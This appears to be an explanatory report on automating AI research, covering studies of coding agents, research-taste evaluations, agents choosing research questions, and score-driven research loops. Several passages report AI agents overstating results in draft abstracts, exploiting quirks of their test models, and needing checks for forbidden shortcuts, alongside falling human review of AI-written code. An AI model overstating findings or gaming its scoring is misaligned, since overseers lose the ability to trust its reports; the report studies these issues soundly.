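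The evidence that research tasks are complements is fairly good, though indirect. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found complements in every field and a typical elasticity of about 0.5. That study compared different combinations of people, so it doesn't directly measure how well machines substitute for them. The history of computing also suggests that tasks are complements. A computer can finish a regression in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

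### When automation makes human work more valuable

If a project needs every step, improving some steps can make the others more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that workers' income can therefore rise while machines take over part of their job. Economists use the term "O-ring" for work in which one bad part can ruin the whole, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

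In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the quality of a project is the product of the qualities of its tasks. If a researcher gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 59%. If an agent takes over three of the steps and makes no mistakes, the chance rises to 81%. The researcher can also spend the freed time on the other two steps. If that raises the chance of getting each one right to 95%, the chance for the whole project rises to 90%.

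The researcher's care also matters more with the perfect agent. Improving one human step from 90% to 95% used to add 3.3 percentage points to the project's chance of success, and now adds 4.5. If the agent instead gets each of its three steps right only 70% of the time, the same improvement adds 1.5 points, because the project will probably fail anyway.

The value of a human step can keep rising until AI can do that step too, and then that value may disappear. Rising demand for a researcher's judgement therefore doesn't show that agents won't take over that work. The number of researchers a laboratory needs also depends on how many projects it wants. If each researcher can finish five times as many projects and the laboratory wants no more than before, it needs a fifth as many researchers.

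AI can take over a step even when people still do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a sequence in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. In the arithmetic project, an agent might write the test, select the problems for it and run it. A researcher might select slightly better problems in 15 minutes, but would first need an hour to understand the agent's program, while the agent waited. Letting the agent do all three steps could be faster. Consistent with this, the paper finds that in existing automation, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it.

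A list of tasks that AI can and can't do therefore doesn't reliably show who will end up doing them. Complementarity keeps people doing some tasks that AI seems able to take over, while chaining leads to AI doing some tasks that seem to need a person.

### Computing power and experiment time

Even if no step needed a person, the time spent waiting for models to train would limit the speed-up. Suppose agents took over the whole 100-hour project, including the decisions and the checking, and worked ten times as fast as people. If 15 of those hours were spent waiting for training, they would not shrink. The other 85 would fall to 8.5, so the project would take 23.5 hours, a speed-up of 4.3 times rather than 10. Infinitely fast agents could raise the speed-up only to 6.7 times.

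More computers help up to a point. The team in the arithmetic project can train its two models side by side, but each training run's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Teams in the same company also compete for chips. If agents let every team prepare its experiments ten times as fast, the experiments will queue unless the company buys more computing power. The agents need some of that power too, and in August OpenAI's agents were already working about three times as many hours as its researchers.

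A company with a fixed number of chips can still speed up its research, but only by choosing or running experiments better. A researcher who notices at the start that worked solutions are longer than bare answers can include the third version of the text in the first round and avoid a second one. Agents can also write more efficient training code, which lets the same chips run more experiments.

This limit varies by field. Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, and much less in drug development or particle physics. AI research has features of both, because writing the code is mostly thinking, but researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

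### Two studies of software developers

Software is the best place to test these models, because developers record nearly every step of their work. They save related changes as a "commit", then group commits into a "pull request", which colleagues review before the changes are added to the shared code. Developers periodically publish a version for users, called a "release".

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

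The gain shrinks at each stage between writing code and publishing it, as the models of complements predict. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so human effort limits output more than it does under Amdahl's law, where the elasticity is 0.5. By their formula, if existing code and new human effort start with equal weight in a stage, an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only 26%.

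Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole gap, since lines of code can exaggerate output here as they did at Anthropic. Large releases also take time, so some projects that developers began with agents may not have reached one yet. The study's app-store data suggest a further obstacle after release. New apps became more common from mid-2025 in most of the four stores it examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them, and we can't tell which from the data.

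*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a single company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on the tools.

Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other methods gave average effects of only 14 to 18%, and neither result was statistically conclusive, but the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also think their findings are an upper bound for the industry,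 because conditions at the company were so favourable.

Engineers don't seem to have inflated the number of pull requests just to meet the target. The pull requests became larger, and longer working days explain little of the increase. But the engineers could not review them all as before, because the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

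The share of changes that received written comments from people fell from 39% to 21% while the volume of changes grew 3.1 times, so the number of commented reviews grew about 1.7 times. That is close to the growth in the number of reviewers, which means each reviewer did roughly as much careful reviewing as before. The bottleneck that the theory predicts was there, and the company got past it by letting people approve more changes without comment and giving much of the checking to AI.

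The rate at which developers reversed changes stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality did not drop sharply. However, code that works today but is hard to maintain in two years would not show up in that rate. The 1.46-fold gain also includes the effect of lighter human review, so a laboratory that kept the old standard of review would probably gain less.

### How far the software evidence applies to research

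AI developers' software shows some signs of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so ordinary AI use may not reduce review much. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before agents were common, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

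The precise numbers are unlikely to carry over to research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not hold elsewhere. Code is only one input to research, and a team may write a perfect program for an experiment that wasn't worth running. A company can also reverse a faulty software change within minutes of noticing it, while a mistaken finding may go unnoticed for longer as other teams build on it. Both differences suggest human judgement will limit research more than it limits software.

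Other features of research code favour agents. Much of it is new and needs to work for only one project. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer codebases and by a statistically uncertain 12% in those from before 2022. Agents may therefore help more with building a small experiment from scratch than with modifying a decade-old product.

A comparable study of research would have to follow the work from code to experiments, and then to findings that other researchers rely on. OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher measures an early stage of that sequence, and the software studies found the largest gains in the early stages.

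## Choosing the research question

As agents make experiments easier to run, choosing which ones to run matters more. Anthropic's staff, working with its models, already produce more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to judge, before the outcome is known, which questions, ideas and results deserve further work. So far companies have mostly left that judgement to people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of how well agents choose experiments, cites an early 2026 METR assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

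### Three decisions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions that people often treat as one: choosing the area, formulating a question within it, and selecting which results to show. In the arithmetic project, someone first decided to study how language models learn arithmetic rather than, say, how they translate. The team then formulated the specific question about worked solutions. When several such projects have finished, someone will decide which to publish.

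A system that makes only the second decision is often called fully autonomous. The AI Scientist, which writes complete machine-learning papers, works within a subfield that its user names, and the developers of its second version picked the most promising papers to submit. The label is fair for the run itself, in which the system came up with an idea, tested it and wrote it up. The human decisions are also easy to overlook, since naming a subfield takes only a sentence.

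Choosing the research area and selecting which paper to show can both change what we learn from a demonstration. Suppose a system writes a good paper one time in five. If developers run it ten times, they have an 89% chance of getting at least one good paper (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and readers who see only that paper will think the system is much better than it is. The choice of area matters because whoever makes it rules out most possible research questions and usually supplies the reason for asking the rest.

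### An agent that picks its own questions

Fujimura built a system in which a person sets only a broad area and an agent picks the question. The published study covers every run. Each run involves four agents. A management agent starts the session and passes on messages, but gives no research advice. The research agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, chooses the question, carries out the study on a laptop and writes the paper. A critic, running GPT-6 Astra, comments once on the research agent's five best candidate questions without seeing the scores the research agent gave them. After the paper is written, a reviewer, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reruns the study from its records, and the research agent has two hours to respond.

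The research agent starts by writing down the first three questions that come to mind. It may choose one of them, but it can't give them more than 2 out of 5 for being non-obvious. Next it lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, looks for fields outside computer science where they remove an obstacle, and writes at least twelve more questions. Then it puts each question through six checks:

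| Check | A question fails if |
|---|---|
| Need | The study would be possible without the new technology |
| Earlier work | Someone has already applied the technology, or another method, to the same problem |
| Open answer | The main result follows from definitions or from the way the data came about |
| Ground truth | Nobody can check the AI's judgements against public data |
| Access | The agent can't use the technology or its published outputs |
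| Consequence | No decision depends on the answer |

The agent can revise a question that fails one of the first four checks, but has to discard one that fails either of the last two. "Do worked solutions contain more text than bare answers?" would fail the third check, because the answer is yes by definition. The agent then looks for earlier work on the five best candidates and tries out the top three. After hearing from the critic, it picks the one with the highest total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

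Five of the checks concern whether the question is new and answerable. Only the last concerns whether the answer matters, and the agent judges that itself. Nothing forces the agent to be strict. In one run, it noted that its question didn't really need a recent technology but kept the question.

### How a sentence about the area changed the questions

Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs and changed the instructions along the way. The largest shifts in the agent's questions coincided with changes to the one or two sentences about the area. These five runs show the range:

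| Area in the instructions | Model | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-6 Sol | 2 of 2 in mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, for future AI researchers to read | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| Computer science, for people in the field to read | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Ranking in document search |
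| No field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of pollutants, in drinking water |
| The same hint, starting from recent technologies | GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 17 on societal problems | Forecasts based on wastewater |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because the model and its working environment were the same. With the field set to computer science, none of the 15 candidates concerned a societal problem. After Fujimura removed the field and added the hint, 14 of 15 did. Even this comparison wasn't controlled, because the new version also named different readers and included an instruction not to take topics from the limits on the agent's own storage and computing time. The agent had apparently done that in an earlier run, where 7 of its 15 candidates were about compression,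 storage, caching or removing duplicates.

The topics proposed depended on the model too. With nearly the same description of the area, 15 of 18 candidates from Claude Opus 5.5 were about AI behaviour or research practice, compared with 4 of 15 from GPT-6.1 Sol in the next run. A laboratory that sets an area and leaves the rest to an agent therefore also chooses an agenda when it chooses the model, probably without knowing what that agenda is.

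### The five reported runs

Fujimura then froze the instructions and reported five consecutive runs. The research agent wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, and took 33 to 72 minutes per run to choose one. In one run it asked whether satellite data can reveal a single year's change in tree cover, and in another it asked how to train a mapping program to find small wetlands. Each run produced a revised paper without research advice from a person.

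Many candidate questions failed for practical reasons. In the last run, the agent's second-highest-scoring question was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, but the agent couldn't access the software. The critic changed what the agent compared or measured in every run, but never changed which question the agent chose.

Although no run had access to the others, four of the five chosen studies used the same kind of satellite data, and the first idea in every run was about heat. The procedure partly explains this overlap, because few recent technologies come with public outputs and public data to check them against. But a laboratory that ran a hundred of these agents might still get far fewer than a hundred different questions.

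Reporting every run was supposed to remove the third decision, and it mostly did. Fujimura's plan excluded the first of the five runs, a pilot, but Fujimura decided to count it after seeing three later results, and disclosed this. The agent still chose what to emphasise within each paper. One draft's abstract led with the largest of four estimates. Another draft presented an improvement as a finding even though scrambled data had produced changes just as large. The reviewer objected to both, and the agent rewrote them.

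Two AI models from other companies then reviewed the final papers on a ten-point scale. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave an average score of 5.4, and Meta's Muse Wonder gave 4.1. Both scored the papers much higher for correctness than for novelty, and in 19 of 20 reviews they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura thinks the system's main weakness is choosing questions whose answers matter and are still open.

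The study has a single author, and no people have evaluated the papers. Fujimura didn't test the system without the checks or without the critic, so we can't tell whether either helped. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also the management agent, drafted the paper about the study under Fujimura's direction. The runs are good evidence that an agent can pick a question it can finish. We don't know whether people who manage wetlands or forests would have wanted these answers.

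### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues showed that research ideas can look better on paper than they turn out to be in practice. In the first, from 2024, experts who didn't know who had written each idea rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though slightly less feasible. In the second, researchers carried out ideas from the first study, and the AI's advantage disappeared. The models are now old, but ideas still need to be tried before they are judged, because a reader can see at once that an idea is unusual but may need weeks of work to learn why nobody has done it.

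More recent evidence also suggests that agents are weaker at choosing an approach than at choosing a topic. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that people published in those areas in 2026. Human papers don't match each other closely, so the study used the similarity among the 2026 papers as its baseline. The AI proposals' similarity to the human papers was about 26% of that baseline for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the human papers, but seldom used the same concrete approaches or research plans.

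A brilliant proposal that no one else had thought of would also score badly on this test. To allow for that, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected success, and the ones that matched no human paper did worst. Some of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small and cheap, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

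Kanke used strong models, and other agents carried out nearly all of their proposals. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The judges thought only 73 of those 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have listed. Of all the experiments the agents ran, 5% opened a new direction. The models also tended to propose similar experiments. For one paper, the four larger models all listed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as teams.

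Kanke concludes that today's agents are better at checking a paper and extending it in predictable ways than at finding new directions. That seems right, but Kanke didn't compare the agents with humans. If six researchers each proposed five experiments after reading a new paper, many of their proposals would probably be obvious too.

Single suggestions from AI can still surprise experts. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a suggestion from Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates and compares hypotheses. Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to break up certain clusters of molecules. Co-Scientist proposed sticking them together instead, which might keep the cell from reading a particular gene. The researchers found the idea attractive in concept, as Si's experts did with the AI's ideas before anyone had tried them.

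### Anthropic's test of the next step

Researchers also make smaller choices all day about what to try next. Anthropic tested its models on these choices using real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did.

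Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, and almost any alternative looks good next to a known mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that the newer model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time.

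We can combine the two results to see how much the selection matters. Suppose the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and a share w of all moments are detours. The model's overall success rate is then 64w + 20(1 − w) per cent, which reaches 50% only when w is about 0.68. This means researchers would have to be about to go wrong at roughly two-thirds of all moments for the model to succeed half the time.

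The AI judge's comparison may also have been unfair to the researcher. The judge had information that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's proposal, which might have led to a longer one. As a Claude model, the judge may also prefer reasoning that resembles its own. It didn't favour the model every time in the second set of moments, but it could still lean that way.

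The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so chance could move each figure by eight or nine points, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test also covers only steps within a problem that someone had already chosen to investigate.

### When researchers disagree with each other

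Using human judges avoids some of these problems, but experts often disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement on which of two was better was 53%, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that the researchers felt strongly about.

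Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs with a clear gap between the scores, on which they estimated that researchers agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of these pairs. Most models were close to chance, although with so few pairs each result could be off by about ten points. So models seem to do worse than experts where experts mostly agree. It's hard to define good performance on the many proposals where experts disagree.

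*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested how often models chose the next research step that a paper's authors had suggested, using 19 machine-learning papers. Each model saw a project's findings and two possible next steps, one suggested by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. Every pair was shown in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first. Eight models, most of them from late 2025, consistently chose the authors' step in 45% to 67.5% of the pairs and consistently rejected it in 15% to 36%. The models often rejected it on the same pairs, with at least four of the eight doing so on 24 of the 80. A common pattern was to prefer testing a method at a larger scale or in more settings over improving the method itself.

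In a trial with ten people, 61% of the answers matched the authors' choice. Each person saw a pair in only one order, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the models' results. It does show that disagreeing with the authors isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may have suggested a step that suited their own skills or funding, and the other step may have been just as good.

### A research loop with one person's taste

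If taste differs between researchers, a laboratory might want its agents to follow one particular researcher's taste. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this in a study of a four-legged robot learning in simulation to walk around obstacles. They built a model of one researcher's taste from 12 stated convictions and a series of interviews. One of the model's 54 entries reads "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me".

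Zhang and colleagues ran the same research loop with and without this taste model. Agents in one run consulted the model whenever they had to decide what to search for, which experiment to run, what to analyse and what to do next, while agents in the other made those decisions from the written project description. Before each experiment, agents in both runs had to write down what they expected and what would prove them wrong.

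| | With the taste model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses that failed, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training the robot's controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Best score after adding a filter to a trained controller | 92.4 | Not tried |
| Experiments that adjusted a controller after training | 5 | 0 |

The taste model changed which approaches the agents tried, but it didn't make them better at guessing what would work. Its numerical predictions were often wrong, and some of the ideas it rated highest became the failures that used the most resources. The researcher's profile listed adjusting the controller after training as one of four approaches worth exploring, and only the agents with access to that profile tried it. Those agents also passed lessons from one line of research to another. The other agents identified the same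 fault in the training data in seven separate lines of research before one of them acted on it. A shared list of failures might have prevented this repetition without any model of taste.

Different researchers operated the two versions, so some of the differences may be due to the operators. The project description that both versions used also contained much of the same researcher's taste, including the demand for explanations and a score weighted towards difficult settings, so the versions differed only in how much of that taste they were given. The finding that agents can follow someone's research preferences without scoring higher is still useful, because a laboratory may want its agents to pursue its interests for reasons that no score captures.

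### Can AI learn research taste?

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) makes the most direct case that AI can learn to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. It starts from the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. In science, citations are a rough record of that verdict. One model learns from citations to pick the better of two papers, and another learns to propose ideas that the first model rates highly. The second model's ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than those of the models it was compared with.

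Citations are a poor training signal, however. Trehan and Chopra point out that citation counts depend heavily on the fame of the authors and their laboratories, the prestige of the journal or conference, and personal connections. Citations also take years to accumulate. A model trained on them might learn which topics were popular when its data ended. Training on older papers provides plenty of known outcomes, but the model may simply have memorized which papers became famous.

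Feedback is much faster when the question is already fixed. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing power a model needs, running experiments one after another, to reach an expert's score on a given research problem. By its definition, a model that needs half as much as the expert has twice the expert's experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight tasks and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. For the best models, this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but their test doesn't measure it.

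Anthropic suggests that research taste may turn out to be like explaining why a joke is funny, which models failed at first but later learned. The comparison is reasonable, but a person can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, while someone who picks a new research field may not know for ten years whether it was a good choice. But people develop taste with the same slow feedback and far fewer examples than a model could study, so slow feedback can't be a complete barrier.

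Another objection is that researchers use much of their taste without being able to state it. The robot study is mildly encouraging, because 42 of the 54 entries in the taste model came from interviews and included views that the researcher had not put into words before. But the researcher was approving or editing drafted answers, and may have agreed with well-phrased principles without ever having acted on them. A better test would be whether the model could predict which projects the researcher later took on.

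Anthropic also argues that taste may matter less than people think, because breakthrough ideas are years apart and most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents with mediocre taste could still do a great deal of useful research. This is plausible for a company that knows which scores it wants to improve, but much less so in a field where people haven't agreed on what counts as progress.

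### What will work and what matters

The word "taste" covers both the ability to predict whether an experiment will work and the separate ability to decide whether the answer would be worth having.

Suppose the arithmetic team has one free week. One experiment has a 90% chance of giving a clear answer, which the team values at 1. Another has only a 20% chance, but the team values its answer at 10. The expected values are 0.9 and 2, so the second experiment is the better choice. If the team valued the second answer at 4, its expected value would be 0.8, and the first experiment would be better. Better forecasts would make the probability estimates more accurate, but the team couldn't learn from running more experiments whether to value the second answer at 10 or 4.

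Prediction is the more promising part for AI because each experiment tests it. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a system for making such predictions. An agent can propose far more changes to a training program than it has the computing power to test, so a separate model picks which ones to try. Some disagreements between experts are also about prediction. Baig and colleagues found that the safety researchers sometimes disagreed about how well a technique would work, and sometimes because one of them had misread a proposal. Evidence could settle many of these disagreements.

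Kanke's agents were only moderately good at predicting whether their experiments would reach targets the agents had set. Their probability forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for assuming the same success rate for every experiment. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the original paper and the descriptions of the experiments, so the agents' own reading and searching had added nothing measurable to their forecasts.

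Agents may also judge an experiment valuable because it is likely to succeed. The experiments that Kanke's agents ranked first reached their targets 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those they ranked last. Yet an experiment that is almost certain to succeed teaches us little. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter targets, and their sound experiments reached only a quarter of them. These two models also proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. A company that rewarded agents for successful predictions could push them towards safer questions.

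Deciding what matters also involves some forecasting, such as how many other teams would use a result. The rest depends on what people want. In Fujimura's development runs, the agent studied computer caches under one set of instructions and pollutants in drinking water under another. A good forecaster could estimate how much computing time a better cache would save and how many people drink the water, but it couldn't work out from those numbers how much of one benefit to give up for the other. The economist Ajay Agrawal, whom 张 quotes, considers asking questions the most valuable part of research today. 张 goes further and treats choosing the question, and deciding what counts as a meaningful answer, as fundamentally human work. An AI system could propose priorities and might argue for them well. But if the research is supposed to serve a hospital's patients or a company's customers, someone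 has to be able to tell the system that its priorities are wrong.

### What an automated researcher would need

To make all three decisions, an automated researcher would first need to know who its research is for and what those people would do differently with the answer. Fujimura's sixth check covers what they would do differently, but the agent completes it without speaking to anyone. A more capable system would ask them, notice when they disagree, and be able to conclude that a different area would serve them better.

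An automated researcher would also need forecasts better than a quick reader's guess and a memory of what earlier projects had tried. It would have to drop weak directions in time, which agents often fail to do. Many copies working at once would need some way to avoid all choosing the same question. The rule for which results to report would have to be fixed before the results come in, whether a person or a machine applies it.

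Kanke proposes a test that comes closer to the real job. An agent would get a fixed budget, divide it among its own experiments and change its plans after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget for comparison. To also cover the choice of area, the test would have to start earlier, with a budget and a group of people who need something but haven't yet worked out what to ask.

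## Handing over problems whose results can be scored

Once someone has chosen a question and a way to score the answers, an agent can do much of the remaining work by repeatedly trying answers and scoring them. The arithmetic team, for example, could choose a fixed test of 200 sums and ask an agent to find the training text that gives a small model the highest score. The agent needs a program that returns a score and enough computing power to run it many times, but it doesn't need to be told why the team cares about arithmetic.

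### The propose-and-score loop

The agent reads the current code and proposes a change, such as showing the model short sums before long ones. It edits the code, trains the model and gets a score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. If the score falls or the program crashes, the agent restores the previous version and proposes something else.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a very small version of this loop in March 2026. In his system, autoresearch, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. There are three files:

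| File | Contents | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| program.md | Instructions and research strategy | The person |
| train.py | The model and its training method, about 630 lines of code | The agent |
| prepare.py | Preparation of the data | Nobody |

The agent also can't install new software or change the scoring program (techntrek, 2026). The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. Counting by bytes keeps scores comparable if the agent changes how the model splits text into pieces. Each experiment takes about five minutes, so the agent can run about 100 overnight.

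Most proposals fail. Garry's List describes one run in which the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. One of them halved the amount of text the model processes before each update, which let it make more updates in the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Testing them on a larger model was important because a change that helps in a five-minute experiment on a tiny model may be useless anywhere else.

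The loop works less well when there are many different kinds of change to try. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) used it to build a search system for the telecoms company Nokia. The system matches reports of network faults to documents that explain how to fix them. The agents could change the documents' format, the training examples and the model. Their best system put a correct document first for 34% of queries, compared with 38% for the company's best human-built system. The work took 10 weeks instead of 10 months.

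Without explicit guidance, the agents mostly adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate. The agent that built the best system had a description of the techniques behind the human-built system but didn't use them. Agents also stalled or repeated experiments until the researchers wrote a script to restart them. Min and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026, which might search more widely.

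### Learning from a weak teacher

Anthropic applied the loop to a harder problem in April 2026. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study a small version of this problem with two language models. A weak model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and a strong model learns from those labels. The goal is to find a training method that lets the strong model do much better than the weak model.

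The score is the share of a performance gap that the method recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak teacher's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a student that scored 70% would recover half the gap.

In the experiment, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods, which recovered 68%, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of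 them.

The agents had much more time than the researchers. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also invent methods, whereas the researchers were tuning old ones. The comparison shows that $18,000 can buy a lot of progress on a problem like this, but it doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person with the same time and freedom.

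The experiment was scored with a fixed metric, although Anthropic describes it as an open-ended research project. People had done a lot of work to make the problem scorable. They chose the question, the two models and the metric, prepared the data by removing patterns that would have let a model guess the labels, and wrote working code for the earlier methods.

People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking inside the strong model or giving some examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers did. More detailed guidance made things worse. When the researchers prescribed the order of work, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first testing an idea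 on a small scale.

The agents' best method also worked on two other kinds of task, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Performance improved by half a point, which is small enough to be due to chance.

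That last result matters because the small models were stand-ins for powerful systems. The strong model had about four billion parameters, and a method that works only at that scale doesn't help supervise powerful systems. Wen and colleagues found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. But the researchers tried only one method at the larger scale and suspect they adapted it badly, so we don't yet know how often such methods transfer.

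### Faster training code

Anthropic also gives each new model a much simpler problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

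The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speed-up in real training. A company's training code has already had many hours of work, so even a 10% gain may be hard to find. The multiples also exaggerate the practical difference. If the original code took 100 minutes, a fourfold speed-up would save 75 minutes and a 52-fold speed-up would save 98. The human figure is the time needed to reach a particular speed, so we can't infer from it how fast a person could get the code to run with a week of work.

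The rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence of progress, because every model got the same task. It shows that agents have become very good at improving a program when they can time every version and check that it still works.

### Ten alignment failures

Most aims in AI safety can't be measured with a single number. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer to agree with the user). For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks.

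Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Each agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

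A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark, where closing the whole gap means perfect behaviour. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, while the ordinary average would be 50%. A method scores zero if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified, whatever their score.

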